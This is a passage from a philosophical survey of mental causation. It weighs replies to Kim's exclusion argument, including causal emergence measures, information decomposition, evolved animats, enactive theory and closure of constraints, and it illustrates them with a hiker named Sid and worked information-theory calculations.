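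*The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, a chapter of *The Material Mind*, contains a principle that can answer this objection. Whether one event causes another depends on whether it transmits some conserved quantity, such as energy, to the other. Whether a property of the first event is responsible for a property of the second depends on whether there is a law by which instances of the first property tend to produce instances of the second. Neither condition is enough alone. If a radio station is midway between two towns, its signal reaches both at the same time, and a law connects the two arrivals. But neither arrival causes the other, because nothing passes between the towns. When a red billiard ball strikes a white one, energy passes between them, but no law connects the first ball's colour with the second ball's speed, so the colour isn't responsible for the speed.

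Sid's intention does well on the second condition, since people who intend to climb hills tend to climb them. Davidson required strict laws, but this condition does not. Most laws are not strict, so requiring strict ones would also imply that most physical properties have no effects. The property of drawing oxygen from the blood does badly, because brains do that whatever people are doing. The energy condition is harder to apply to legs, since the motor neurons do not supply the energy that lifts the legs. The principle does not make intending and having N1 the same property. According to the chapter, efficacy does not require such an identity, so a critic can still ask why two properties of one event should both be responsible for the climb. An identity theorist who identifies only events must either use the subset account to answer this or identify the properties too and deal with multiple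 realization.

Erik Myin and Farid Zahnoun proposed a different identity in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory* (2018). They keep the idea that mental and physical descriptions can be about one thing, and they agree that once we accept an identity, we no longer need to explain how one side gives rise to the other. But they deny that the physical side has to be a brain process. In their embodied identity theory, an experience is an interaction between a whole organism and its environment. They also think the argument from multiple realization does not address the identity theory's main claim, because it compares different descriptions of an experience with one another, whereas that claim relates the experience itself to its descriptions.

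Their paper is mainly about experience, so applying it to intentions goes further than they do. On the extended account, Sid's intention to reach the top would be something he does with his whole body on the hillside, such as watching the path, shifting his weight and turning aside at the gate. This has an advantage over identifying the intention with N1. The swampman case showed that a burst of neural activity might not be about the view at all, while Sid's dealings with the hill plainly involve it.

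It also threatens to make the intention part of the climb it was supposed to cause. Moore argues that reasons cannot be parts of actions, because a cause must be distinct from its effect in a way that a part is not distinct from its whole. He adds that people form intentions before they act on them, and sometimes never act on them. At breakfast, Sid already intended to climb, but he was interacting with his cereal and not yet with what he would climb.

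The best reply is to think of the intention as a process with stages. Sid's looking up at the summit and lacing his boots are early stages, and they cause later ones, including particular steps he takes. At breakfast the process may consist of checking the weather and packing a bag. The reply is weaker for someone who forms an intention while lying still and does nothing about it for a week. If the reply works, Sid's intention has effects through the same activity that makes it directed at the summit. Identifying the intention with N1 alone also gives it effects, but leaves open whether being an intention has anything to do with them.

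### Separate effects

Lei Zhong (2014) and Tuomas Pernu (2016) defended what philosophers call the autonomy solution, which holds that mental states cause only mental effects and physical states cause only physical effects. Moore sets out their reasoning that if two causes have different effects, they cannot overdetermine the same effect.

Zhong and Pernu use the same two conditions for difference-making as List and Menzies. As in Kim's diagram, M* is Sid's decision to look for another path and P* is its exact physical realizer. If Sid wants to reach the top, he decides to look for another path, and if he did not want to reach the top, he would not make that decision. His wanting therefore makes a difference to M*. But he could have wanted to reach the top and made the same decision with a slightly different realizer, P2*, so his wanting does not guarantee P* and does not cause it. By the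 reasoning behind downward exclusion, the exact neural state that realizes his wanting does not cause M* either.

| | Effect: his decision (M*) | Effect: its exact realizer (P*) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: his wanting to reach the top | Makes a difference | Does not guarantee it |
| Cause: the exact neural state behind the wanting | He would have decided the same without it | Makes a difference |

The last entry assumes that a different neural state would have led to a different exact realizer, as it presumably would in a deterministic brain.

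Daniel Dennett pointed out an unwelcome consequence of such views. If Sid treads on a thorn, his pain makes him believe that he is about to scream, but it does not make him scream. Zhong avoided this by allowing mental states to cause behaviour and social events as well as other mental states, while still denying that they cause the exact physical realizers of those effects. According to Moore, Zhong now rejects closure, so that mental states can cause physical effects.

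Moore objects that giving mental and physical causes separate effects does not protect mental causes from Edwards's dictum. P* fixes M*, so Sid's wanting still seems to play no causal role, even in producing M*. Zhong's wider view faces the same threat, because the physical details of Sid's walking seem to determine that he is walking.

Moore then offers a repair based on the causal theory of action. If M* is an action, such as Sid's kicking the gate open, the theory implies that M* needs a mental cause, so Edwards's dictum must be wrong in implying that this cause is unnecessary.

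This creates a problem about supervenience. If the same movement can occur without being a kick, the movement does not determine whether Sid kicked. Moore considers several solutions, including making supervenience weaker than most non-reductive physicalists would accept and reasoning about impossible situations. His simplest suggestion is that local physical facts determine only the intrinsic features of what happens, which for a sunburn would not include its having come from the sun. Actions can still supervene on the physical if their physical base includes their history. But this solution works best for features that depend partly on where something came from, such as being an action. It does not obviously help with Sid's decision, unless a decision also has to have a certain kind of cause to be a decision.

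Another weakness of the dual-effects reply is the line it draws between mental and physical effects. Zhong and Pernu show that Sid's wanting does not guarantee an *exact* physical state, but some physical effects are not exact. Suppose that a motion sensor at the top of the hill records whether anyone weighing more than 50 kilograms has arrived by two o'clock. A few more or fewer spikes in Sid's brain would not change the reading, but the reading would be different if he had not wanted to go up. His wanting therefore makes a difference to the reading, which is a physical effect. The same conditions that make mental states causes of mental effects also make them causes of physical effects, as long as those effects are coarse enough.

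## Measuring causation at the level of the whole agent

A few more or fewer spikes in Sid's brain would not change whether he reaches the top of the hill. Some neuroscientists have tried to turn observations like this into a calculation. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, modelled simple systems at a fine and a coarse scale and measured how effective the causes were at each. The coarse scale sometimes scored higher, even though the fine scale fully determined it, a result they call causal emergence. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel calls it "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real". If he is right, such a calculation could show that Sid's intention has a causal role that descriptions of his individual neurons do not capture.

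### Four states or two

The measure is called effective information. To calculate it, an experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is how much knowing the state that was set reduces uncertainty about the next state, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

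Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, applies the measure to a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves at random to any of those three. Once in state 4, it stays there. Suppose states 1 to 3 are neural realizers of Sid's intention to climb, and in state 4 he has no such intention.

```
                       Next state
                    1     2     3     4
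From 1, 2 or 3     1/3   1/3   1/3    0
From 4              0     0     0     1

Uncertainty about the next state:         log2(4)           = 2.00 bits
Left after setting state 1, 2 or 3:       log2(3)           = 1.58 bits
Left after setting state 4:                                   0.00 bits
Average left over all interventions:      3/4 × log2(3)     = 1.19 bits
Effective information:                    2.00 − 1.19       = 0.81 bits
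```

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, "intends to climb", gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each state half the time, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing which state was set removes all of it. The effective information is 1 bit, so the coarse description scores higher.

A description with two states can carry at most 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for one with four, so grouping has a cost. Hoel explains how the gain can exceed it by dividing effective information into three factors:

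```
effective information = log2(number of states) × (determinism − degeneracy)
```

Determinism is 1 if every state has a single possible successor and 0 if every successor is equally likely. Degeneracy measures how much different states converge on the same successors. In Sid's case, grouping raises determinism from 0.41 to 1, while degeneracy is zero in both descriptions, so all of the gain comes from removing noise. Another of Hoel's examples is a network of six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. The network has no noise, but it scores only 2.43 bits out of a possible 6 because many of its states lead to the same next state. Grouping the gates removes this convergence and raises the score to 3 bits.

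Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that people can communicate reliably over a noisy line if they choose their signals well. If a sender used Sid's four states as four signals, the receiver would often misunderstand, because they could not tell which of the first three had been sent. Using only two signals, "one of the first three" and "the fourth", the sender would send less per step but the receiver would make no errors.

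### Using the same interventions at both scales

The two calculations differ in more than scale. To set "intends to climb" half the time, the experimenter sets each of states 1, 2 and 3 on a sixth of the trials and state 4 on half of them. In the calculation with four states, each was set on a quarter. The comparison therefore changes the interventions as well as the description. Changing one at a time gives a different picture:

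| How often the experimenter sets each state | Described with four states | Described with two states |
|---|---|---|
| States 1 to 4: a quarter of the trials each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| States 1 to 3: a sixth each; state 4: half | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the same interventions, the two descriptions carry the same information. The extra 0.19 bits come from setting state 4 more often. The data-processing inequality implies that merging states cannot increase the information between interventions and effects if the probabilities of the interventions stay the same.

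Hoel acknowledges that choosing a coarse model "warps" the distribution of interventions, and that this lets the model use more of the system's causal capacity. One objection is that the experimenter then imposes the result. Hoel replies that nature may also act on a system with statistical regularities that suit a coarse description. Perhaps the weather and Sid's friends put him into and out of the intention about equally often, without favouring any particular realizer. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the score depend on Sid's surroundings as well as his brain.

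Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, compare three ways of choosing the interventions. The first uses the frequencies with which the system's states actually occur, but a system that has settled permanently into one state then has no causes. The second treats all possible states equally, which can make remote alternatives count. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it counts as a cause too. The third considers only states close to the actual one, much as Lewis did. Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence with all three methods and with every one of the dozen or so measures of causation they examined.

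That makes it unlikely that causal emergence is a quirk of effective information. But they tested the measures on a model with sixteen fine-grained states in two groups, designed so that the system always jumps from one group to the other. The coarse description was therefore perfectly reliable, whatever the noise within the groups. The result shows that many measures can score a coarse scale higher than a fine one, but not how often real brains have a coarse scale that warrants the higher score.

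### A share for every scale

*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) revised the theory to address two faults. The original relied on setting all states equally often, and it identified a single best scale, although a brain or a computer seems to work at several. The new version removes the number of states from the formula and tracks the remaining score, determinism minus degeneracy, as states merge step by step. For Sid's four states, the score starts at 0.41, rises to 0.58 when two of the realizers merge, and reaches 1 when all three do. The finest scale therefore contributes 0.41, the intermediate one 0.17 and the coarsest 0.42.

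This also changes what the theory implies about exclusion. In the original version, the scale with the highest score seemed to exclude the finer ones, which reversed Kim's argument. Hoel now says that coarser scales add to the causal contribution of the finest scale without overriding it.

He also shows that the revised score can favour a coarse scale when the interventions match, as it does in Sid's case. If the experimenter sets each of the four states on a quarter of the trials, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The revised score divides this by the most that each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the four-state description scores 0.41 and the coarse one scores 0.81. The coarse description scores higher because it draws fewer distinctions and a larger share of them make a difference, although it contains no additional information. It is easier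 to guarantee that Sid will still intend to climb than that he will be in one particular neural state.

A reductionist will say that this makes the coarse description a better summary, not an additional cause. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls a version of this view the "null hypothesis" of reductionism, which holds that large-scale descriptions are useful only because nobody can compute with all the details. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* argues that many arguments for emergence have shown only that large-scale variables describe a system better, not that they have greater causal power. Hoel's measures do more than summarize observed data, because they use interventions. But he calculates the coarse scale's score entirely from the transitions at the fine scale. Kim could accept all of these scores and still say that, on each occasion, a particular neural state produced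 the next one.

The conclusions we can draw from the numbers therefore depend on our theory of causation. If causes are difference-makers, a high score is good evidence that Sid's intention is suitable to cite and to intervene on. In effect, the calculation quantifies Yablo's idea of proportionality. But it gives people who think causes must produce their effects no reason to change their minds.

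Causal emergence also disappears if every fine-grained state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. Hoel leaves open whether fundamental physics is like this. He adds that causation would disappear from a causal model of the whole universe anyway, because nobody would be outside it to intervene. Even if he is right, the randomness in a model of Sid's neurons might reflect only what the model leaves out. The advantage of the coarse scale would then depend on where the modeller stopped adding detail. The measure would still have uses. *Emergence* (2025) describes how Klein and colleagues applied it to networks of interacting proteins in more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones.

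### Information that no single part carries

In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Fernando Rosas and colleagues ask whether some feature of the whole helps to predict the future in a way that no individual part does, rather than comparing two scales. Their method, information decomposition, separates the information that several parts carry into what one part carries alone, what several parts duplicate, and what only the combination provides.

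Two switches could change at random every second while the number turned on always stays even or always stays odd. The position of one switch would not help predict either switch a second later, but both positions together would reveal whether the number will be even or odd, which is 1 bit of information about the future. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because a feature of the whole predicts a later feature of the whole without predicting any individual part. When a feature of the whole predicts what individual parts will do, they call it downward causation. They illustrate the theory with Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), a model of flocking birds, and electrical recordings from the brain.

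In these cases the whole predicts more than any part alone, but no more than all the parts together, since anyone who knows the positions of both switches knows whether the number is even. Kim's physical base for an intention is many neurons together, so a comparison with single parts does not answer him. Hoel separately objects that the method relies on correlations in a system's actual behaviour. If the elements in a ring copy one another and all stay off, nothing varies and the correlation is zero, even though each element completely controls the next.

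### Two animats with the same score

None of these measures involves goals, and a lamp and its switch can score perfectly on reliability. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks what a system would need in order to have a goal of its own. Her animats are simulated organisms at the bottom of a grid measuring 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat can move one unit sideways at each step. It has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.

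An animat's brain has up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. The brains began with no connections. In each generation, a program favoured the animats that had correctly caught or avoided the most blocks, and random mutations altered their wiring. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 independent populations had produced animats with perfect scores.

Six of those 13 had evolved feedback connections, and Albantakis compares one of them with one of the seven that had not. In the animat without feedback, signals pass only forward from the sensors to the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also affect each other. She measures this difference with integrated information, a quantity from Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. Roughly, it is the causal information lost when a system is divided into parts in the way that loses the least. It is zero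 for a purely feedforward network and above zero for the two elements that affect each other. On this theory, those two elements form a single entity with its own causal borders, whereas any border around the feedforward elements would be arbitrary.

Both animats look as if they are trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis considers this description accurate and useful, but thinks it reflects the experimenter's selection rule and the habits of human observers. People see the animats as acting with intention, she writes, but "the reason for this lies within ourselves, not within the animats." She doesn't attribute a goal to the integrated animat either, because its two hidden elements could at best register something like "same" or "different". She holds that only a unified entity can have goals, and that a real goal would need far more internal structure.

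Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, looked at the causes of particular movements. They evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Catch | Avoid | Sensors | Populations scoring at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Size 1 | Size 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |
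| One sensor | Size 1 | Size 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |

They then traced the causes of each movement back for up to 15 steps. The chains inside the animats were longer in the two harder conditions, which needed more memory. The successful animats with one sensor relied more on their hidden elements than the baseline animats did. Those with the hard task did not, but the immediate causes of their movements were spread over more elements. The same movement by the same animat could also have different causes at different times.

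These results show that an agent's actions can depend to varying degrees on internal causes, but they do not yet show that any of those causes is a goal. A memory of which way a block was drifting is also an internal cause, and it would be just as useful to an animat that avoided small blocks.

### A functionalist answer

A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causal roles, can object to Albantakis that having a goal means having a state that plays a certain role in guiding behaviour. Two animats could then have the same goal with different wiring, just as humans and sharks can both be hungry despite their different brains. Albantakis herself says that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task. On this view, feedback is one way of realizing a goal, and often an efficient one, but a system could have goals without it.

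Functionalists still need not find a goal wherever behaviour looks purposeful, because they can ask whether some internal state works like a preference. For example, an experimenter might find a change to the hidden elements that made an animat chase large blocks and avoid small ones, while it could still tell them apart. That would be evidence of a separate state that directs the animat's skills towards one outcome. If no such change exists, the animat may just have reflexes that fit the task. This would not be surprising in an animat with at most four hidden elements, and it could be as true of the integrated animat as of the feedforward one.

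Albantakis could reply that a goal has to matter to someone, and that a cascade of switches contains nobody for it to matter to. This is a serious point about what it is to have a goal, but it is less clearly about efficacy, since both animats caught every small block. If an animat has a goal of its own because it is a unified entity, we still need to know what the goal contributes to the catching.

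### A separate law for the agent

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that neither measures of information nor an observer's attribution of goals can show how a mental state causes what a system does, because predicting behavior is not the same as finding the mechanism behind it. They try to state mathematically when a higher level affects the level below.

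They begin with a proof about when it does not. Let x be the lower-level state and X the higher-level property that supervenes on it. Leaving out the environment, the proof is a substitution:

```
x(next) = p(x, X)     the next lower-level state depends on x and X
X = b(x)              X supervenes on x
x(next) = p(x, b(x))  so the next state depends on x alone
```

The algebra is correct, so we can calculate what the lower level will do without mentioning X. But Ohmura and colleagues define a property as epiphenomenal if its level is dispensable in this way, and a difference-making theorist would reject that definition. By that definition, a room's temperature would have no effect on a thermostat, because we could calculate the thermostat's behaviour from the molecules. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that organisms have mechanisms that respond to temperature and acidity, but say that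 these do not affect the debate about epiphenomenalism.

Their solution is to add to the higher level a sequence of symbols, c, that does not supervene on x. This sequence specifies which equations the feedback mechanism that Ohmura and Kuniyoshi described in *Causal Stance* must enforce. One such equation might be XY = YX, which requires two higher-level functions to give the same result in either order. The sequence c changes according to its own law, which plays the role of the "I" that initiates actions. When c changes, the lower level has a new target and begins to move again, which someone who knew only x could not predict.

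That conclusion follows mainly because they assume that c is independent of x. Any machine or brain that runs the model has to store the symbols somewhere, perhaps in memory cells or the connections between neurons. If the physical base includes that storage, the complete physical state again determines what happens next, apart from outside influences, and c supervenes on that state. By their own definition, c would then be epiphenomenal. *Causal Stance* faced much the same difficulty. The formalization makes it easier to see where the independence comes from, but it does not show that a property can have effects of its own while supervening on everything physical.

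The model describes a system in which one physical part sets targets for another and revises them by its own rules. Most thermostats do not do this, and the model may be a useful account of how an agent switches from one goal to another. But Ohmura and colleagues concede that it is not yet clear how a system could determine *meaningful* goals from within, or how an experimenter could intervene on such symbols in a real brain.

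## Living organization and whole-body constraints as causes

Supporters of the enactive approach think that living things set goals for themselves simply by staying alive. The approach explains mind through the activity of a self-maintaining living body in its environment. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch launched this research programme in 1991 with *The Embodied Mind*. Enactive theorists often start with organisms much simpler than Sid, because they think even a bacterium has something at stake in what it does.

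### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, point out that it responds to changes in concentration along its path rather than to the absolute level, so it has to keep some trace of the recent past.

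A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also ends up in a predictable place, but nobody thinks it was trying to get there. Enactive theorists explain the difference by what the bacterium must do to keep existing. It builds its enzymes and membrane from molecules it takes in, and these let it take in and use more. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this self-production, or autopoiesis, and through it the cell keeps its organization while continually replacing its matter.

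The cell is also precarious, meaning its parts and processes would run down if its own activity stopped, whereas the marble loses nothing by staying on the rim. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, draws a similar contrast between a river and an animal. A river that runs dry has not failed at anything, but an animal that cannot find water has failed, and its body soon stops working properly.

Self-production alone distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. Adaptivity adds a distinction between better and worse conditions, because an adaptive organism can tell which of its current tendencies threaten its survival and counteract them in time. It must also balance the need to open itself to its surroundings to get food against the conflicting need to close itself off from them to remain a separate thing.

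An organism that is self-producing, precarious and adaptive relates to its surroundings according to what they mean for its survival, which enactive theorists call sense-making. A sugar molecule has the same structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hanne De Jaegher define value as how much a situation bears on "the viability of a self-sustaining and precarious process that generates an identity". They think value belongs to the whole organism and shapes everything it does. They refuse to locate it, as many neuroscientists would, in a particular brain system that appraises a situation and passes the result on to other systems.

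Critics whom Froese discusses suspect that describing a cell as "monitoring" or "discriminating" presupposes the mind that the theory was supposed to explain. A bacterium compares the current sugar level with the level a moment ago through a chain of chemical reactions, which we can describe without mentioning what matters to the bacterium. An enactive theorist can reply that the same reactions in a test tube would not be part of anything that could starve. This difference explains why we might credit the cell with a goal, but it does not yet show that the goal affects where the cell swims.

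### From needs to intentions

Sid's hunger fits this account well, but his wish to see the view does not. His metabolism does not depend on the view, and the climb uses energy and might injure him. Froese reports the objection that enactive theorists tie value too closely to self-production to explain, for example, concern for others. Enactive theorists usually reply that patterns of activity in skilled movement and social life can also sustain themselves.

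James and Froese (2025), in *4E Cognition and the Intention-Action Gap*, apply this idea to intentions. They treat habits, identities and narratives as forms of organization that develop together over different lengths of time, and they reject the view that a habit is a fixed response to a stimulus. Suppose Sid goes walking every Saturday. Each walk keeps him fit and in touch with friends who will ask him along next week, which makes further walks more likely. If he stops for a winter, the habit may fade, so it is precarious in its own way. He also thinks of himself as a walker and tells a story about his life in which he has wanted to see this view since he was a boy. The habit, the identity and the story all support his intention to climb today.

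This helps explain why, in the studies that James and Froese cite, people fail to act on their intentions about half the time. An intention may fail because it conflicts with a person's habits, surroundings or sense of who they are, though we tend to blame weak willpower. Someone can intend to go for a run tomorrow, and to become the kind of person who runs, but have an evening routine that keeps them on the sofa. James and Froese compare carrying out an intention to painting, in which each brushstroke changes what the painter can do next. Sid's plan at breakfast similarly leaves open what he will do about a locked gate.

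Intentions could still be causes even if they fail half the time, just as low doses of radiation can cause cancer even though they rarely do. But the account does not show that intentions are causes. Sid's habit might take him up the hill, with his intention present but contributing nothing. James and Froese say they are not addressing the metaphysical status of intentions, so the causal claim needs a separate defence.

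### An audience clapping in time

In 2001, Thompson and Varela proposed that conscious activity is something like an order parameter of the brain, a single variable that summarizes the collective behaviour of many interacting parts. On their view, local neural activity gives rise to a large-scale pattern, which in turn shapes the local activity through downward causation. They also conjectured, in a passage quoted by Cosmelli and Thompson (2012), that consciousness depends on how brain activity is embedded in the body and its surroundings, so there may be no purely internal neural state sufficient for it.

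An audience whose applause falls into a steady beat is a simple example of an order parameter. In a model that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto developed in the 1970s, each person has a natural tempo and adjusts it slightly towards everyone else's. Let θᵢ be person *i*'s position in the clapping cycle, ωᵢ their natural tempo, N the number of people and K the strength of the adjustment:

```
Adjusting to each person:    rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + (K/N) × Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)
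Summarizing the crowd:       r × e^(iψ) = (1/N) × Σⱼ e^(iθⱼ)
Adjusting to the crowd:      rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + K × r × sin(ψ − θᵢ)
```

In the exponents, *i* is the square root of −1. The order parameter, r, is 0 when the claps are evenly spread out and 1 when everyone claps together, and ψ is the crowd's average position in the cycle. The last line is the first line rewritten using the definition in the second. It seems to show the crowd's rhythm pulling each person along, more strongly as r rises, but the first line describes only individuals responding to one another.

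Froese makes this point about order parameters in general. Anyone who says that they have causal effects has to show that they are more than a concise redescription of what the parts do. A difference-making theorist could argue that if one person had clapped a few milliseconds late, the rhythm and its effect on a newcomer would have been almost the same, but if the audience had been out of time, the newcomer would have had no beat to join. The rhythm therefore makes a difference, as Sid's intention does when any of several neural states would have moved his leg. This is a good defence, but it comes from Yablo and from List and Menzies, and it does not depend on the audience being alive.

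Cea (2023) raises a different doubt in *On motivating irruptions*. Thompson and Varela describe downward causation as the influence of a whole on its parts, but Cea denies that experience and local neural activity are related as whole and part. A rhythm consists of claps, but it is much less clear that wanting to see a view consists of neurons firing. If it does not, we would still need a reason to attribute the effects of a large-scale neural pattern to the wanting, even if that pattern influenced individual neurons.

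### The heart and its vessels

In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) base their account on constraints instead of order parameters. A constraint is a structure that changes how a process runs, but whose relevant features stay unchanged on the timescale of that process.

Blood vessels meet both conditions with respect to the flow of oxygen. Their layout stays the same while oxygen passes through, and they carry the oxygen close to every cell instead of leaving it to spread at random. In principle, oxygen could reach every cell fast enough without them, but the chance of this is minute. The constraint makes it very probable without breaking any physical law, since the vessels are physical too.

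Most constraints owe nothing to the process they channel. A sloping board guides a ball, but the ball does not keep the board in repair. In an organism, by contrast, constraints maintain one another:

| Constraint | What it channels | What it needs in order to last | How the other helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | The flow of blood | Oxygen and nutrients for its muscle | The coronary arteries deliver them |
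| Blood vessels | The movement of oxygen to the tissues | Oxygen and nutrients for the cells in their walls | The heart drives the blood that carries them |

We can treat both structures as fixed over a few heartbeats, but their cells wear out over months, and the body can repair the structures only because both have been working. Mossio and colleagues call this mutual dependence closure of constraints. It is unrelated to causal closure, the claim about physical causes in Kim's argument. A real body has a far larger network of constraints, including the lungs that supply oxygen, the enzymes that steer reactions and the pumps in cell membranes.

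Some processes resemble living organization but lack its network of mutually dependent constraints. In the water cycle, the clouds and rivers do not constrain one another, and the sun and the ground keep the cycle going from outside. A thin layer of liquid heated from below comes closer. Above a certain temperature difference, its molecules circulate in regular hexagonal cells, which help maintain the flow of heat that sustains them. But each cell has only one constraint that contributes to its own upkeep.

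Closure of constraints also gives the parts of an organism functions. The function of the heart is to pump blood, because pumping helps to maintain the organization that maintains the heart. A heart that pumps poorly is therefore malfunctioning. The heart's thumping noise does not help to maintain that organization, so a heart that pumped silently would not be malfunctioning.

### What the reply to Kim gives up

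Kim asks what a property of a whole can do that its base has not already done. Mossio and colleagues reply that we have to say what the base includes. If it includes all the parts together with their relations to one another, then the property of the whole is simply that arrangement, and it has no causal powers beyond those of the arrangement. But the arrangement does have powers that other things lack. They compare it with three of them, using a wheel as their example:

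| Compared with | What the wheel has that this lacks |
|---|---|
| Half of the wheel | The complete shape, which allows it to roll |
| The same molecules, not assembled | The bonds and positions that make up the shape |
| Things outside the wheel | The shape, by which the wheel can affect them |

The third comparison matters most for organisms, because constraints act on things outside themselves, as the vessels channel oxygen that is not part of them. "Relatedness is ontological novelty," they write, meaning that putting things into new relations creates something that was not there before, even if the result was predictable.

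This is a good answer to the worry that causal powers drain away to the lowest level, since unconnected molecules do not have the powers of an artery. But it answers the exclusion argument by giving up distinctness, so it does not help a non-reductive physicalist who wants Sid's intention to be distinct from every physical arrangement. Kim also gave up distinctness for properties like being water, and Mossio and colleagues credit him with the idea.

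A plastic heart is also a pump, so multiple realization raises the same difficulty as before. Mossio and colleagues have explained how a particular heart can be a cause, but to show that it affects the blood *as a pump*, they would need to add a claim about difference-making.

### Chance and ancestry

Potter and Mitchell want to show that the organism as a whole can cause what it does. They name eight conditions that together would make this possible, and regard each as a matter of degree. The conditions answer several ways of leaving the organism out of the explanation:

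| What supposedly does the causing | Conditions that are meant to rule this out |
|---|---|
| The environment | The organism keeps itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings, persists over time and is active from within |
| One part of the organism | Its parts are too integrated to work separately |
| The lowest level of physics | Physics leaves outcomes open, different fine details can realize the same pattern, and the organism's history gives patterns their meaning |
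| A belief or desire, with the agent merely the place where it occurs | Things are good or bad for the whole organism, not for its parts |

The bacterium illustrates the condition about integration. Biologists have traced a pathway from the receptor that detects sugar to the flagellum that drives the cell. The cell's metabolic state constantly modifies this pathway, so the same sugar can lead to different movements. The pathway looks self-contained only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant, so it is not sufficient on its own to cause the swimming. But it does not follow that only the whole cell is a cause, since scientists normally find out what one factor does by holding others constant. The pathway can be a cause even though its effect depends on the rest of the cell, just as a spark can cause a fire even though its effect depends on oxygen.

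Potter and Mitchell answer Kim by first denying that the complete physical state of a system determines its next state. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities, and they think this leaves room for a living thing's organization to affect what happens. A neuron, for example, fires if enough signals reach it within a short time. Their exact timing often makes no difference, so many different detailed patterns would have the same effect. Potter and Mitchell conclude, by much the same reasoning as List and Menzies, that the general pattern is the cause.

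It is not clear what indeterminism adds to that reasoning, which Menzies applied to a deterministic brain. Indeterminism also doesn't remove the competing physical cause, since physical causes, including the organization of the nervous system, could still fix the chances of everything the nervous system does. It does bear on a different question, whether the distant past settled what Sid would do today. Potter (2025) pursues that question in his thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, and argues that an agent's choices can be neither predetermined nor a matter of luck.

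The organism's history has a more distinctive role. A change in sugar concentration triggers the bacterium's response, but Potter and Mitchell say we should also ask why the bacterium responds that way. Its ancestors survived because they moved towards food, so natural selection produced cells that do the same. In animals that learn, individual experience also shapes how they respond. Potter and Mitchell call such factors structuring causes. They argue that a neural pattern affects behaviour only because of what it means to the organism, since evolution and learning have set up other neurons to respond to it because of that meaning. A description of only the organism's present physical state would omit this history and meaning.

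Davidson's swampman is a problem for this argument. Suppose lightning created an exact copy of a bacterium in a pond. The copy would have no ancestors, so on this view sugar would mean nothing to it, but it would swim up a sugar gradient just like the original. History affects what a cell does now only through the structure it has left behind, and a copy of that structure works equally well without the history. Potter and Mitchell can answer that ordinary bacteria inherit their structure from ancestors. If sugar had poisoned those ancestors, bacteria alive today would probably swim away from it. Over millions of generations, then, sugar's effects on ancestors make a difference to how their descendants swim. But this makes past benefits a cause of the bacterium's present structure, which is a weaker claim than that the present meaning of sugar moves the flagellum.

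Potter and Mitchell also object to treating Sid's intention as a cause in its own right. They argue that *Sid's having* the intention is what matters, because neurons do not have intentions and an intention cannot exist on its own. Most philosophers who think that intentions cause actions could agree, since on Kim's theory an event is already an object's having a property at a time. The remaining disagreement is over Potter and Mitchell's view that all of Sid's beliefs, desires and intentions, integrated and shaped by his past, amount to Sid himself acting.

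### Doing without separate levels

Sanneke de Haan, an enactive philosopher of psychiatry, rejects the picture that talk of downward causation suggests, in which a person has a mental level above a neural one and each acts on the other. Adding more sugar to a cake mixture makes the whole cake sweeter because the sugar is part of the cake, so changing the sugar is one way of changing the cake. No ingredient level acts upwards on a cake level. Similarly, Sid's desire to see the view and the activity of his neurons would be aspects of one process, which a conversation or a drug could alter.

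Shaun Gallagher, who also works on enactive and embodied theories of mind, disputes parts of de Haan's account. De Haan replies to him and to two other critics, Donovan and Murphy, in *Enactive Causality* (2020). Any account like hers has to explain in what sense it is about causes, since the sweetness of the sugar does not come before the sweetness of the finished cake and is not wholly distinct from it.

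Other writers also reject separate levels. Bich (2012) treats downward causation as a relation between two ways of describing a system rather than an influence of the whole on its parts. The philosopher John Heil, quoted in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Mental Causation and Metaphysical Gloss*, accepts levels of description and organization but not levels of reality. He thinks that when we say the molecules in a wheel moved as they did because the wheel rolled, we are referring to all their interactions at once, not adding a new kind of cause. The same post quotes the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who warns that anyone who breaks a system into parts may lose sight of the constraints that explained its behaviour.

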